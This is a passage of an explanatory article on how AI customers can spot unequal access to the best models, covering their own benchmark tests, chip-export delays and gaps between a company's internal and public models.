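| The allowance on an affordable plan shrinks, or the small model on it stops improving | Measure the cost of each finished job, and use the best model only where it makes a difference |
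| Companies with restricted access sell products that nobody else can match | Consider buying the product instead of waiting for the model |

A single restriction or late release is weak evidence that only a narrow group will benefit. The chip rule makes The Business Times' report on Z.AI more worrying, because the rule could also delay other Chinese developers. The evidence would be much stronger if several of them missed their release dates during 2027 while the best models kept improving.

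Users should also test models on their own work, because a public benchmark can't show which model their subscription gives them. A small firm could save 30 typical jobs, including a few that today's model fails, and rerun them every three months. If published scores rise for a year but the firm's own results don't, it may be getting a weaker model or too little compute. The new models may also be no better at these jobs, so the firm should try them on another company's best model before deciding that it has lost access.

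The hardest sign to detect is a growing gap between public models and those that only staff can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model to outsiders. Outsiders can still look for indirect evidence. A company might announce scientific results from a model that nobody can buy, or let independent investigators compare its internal models with its public ones, as Anthropic did with METR. A customer whose business depends on having the best model could ask the supplier how long its staff used each new model before customers got it. A refusal wouldn't prove that the supplier was holding back better models, but it would be a reason not to sign a long contract that assumes customers get its best one.
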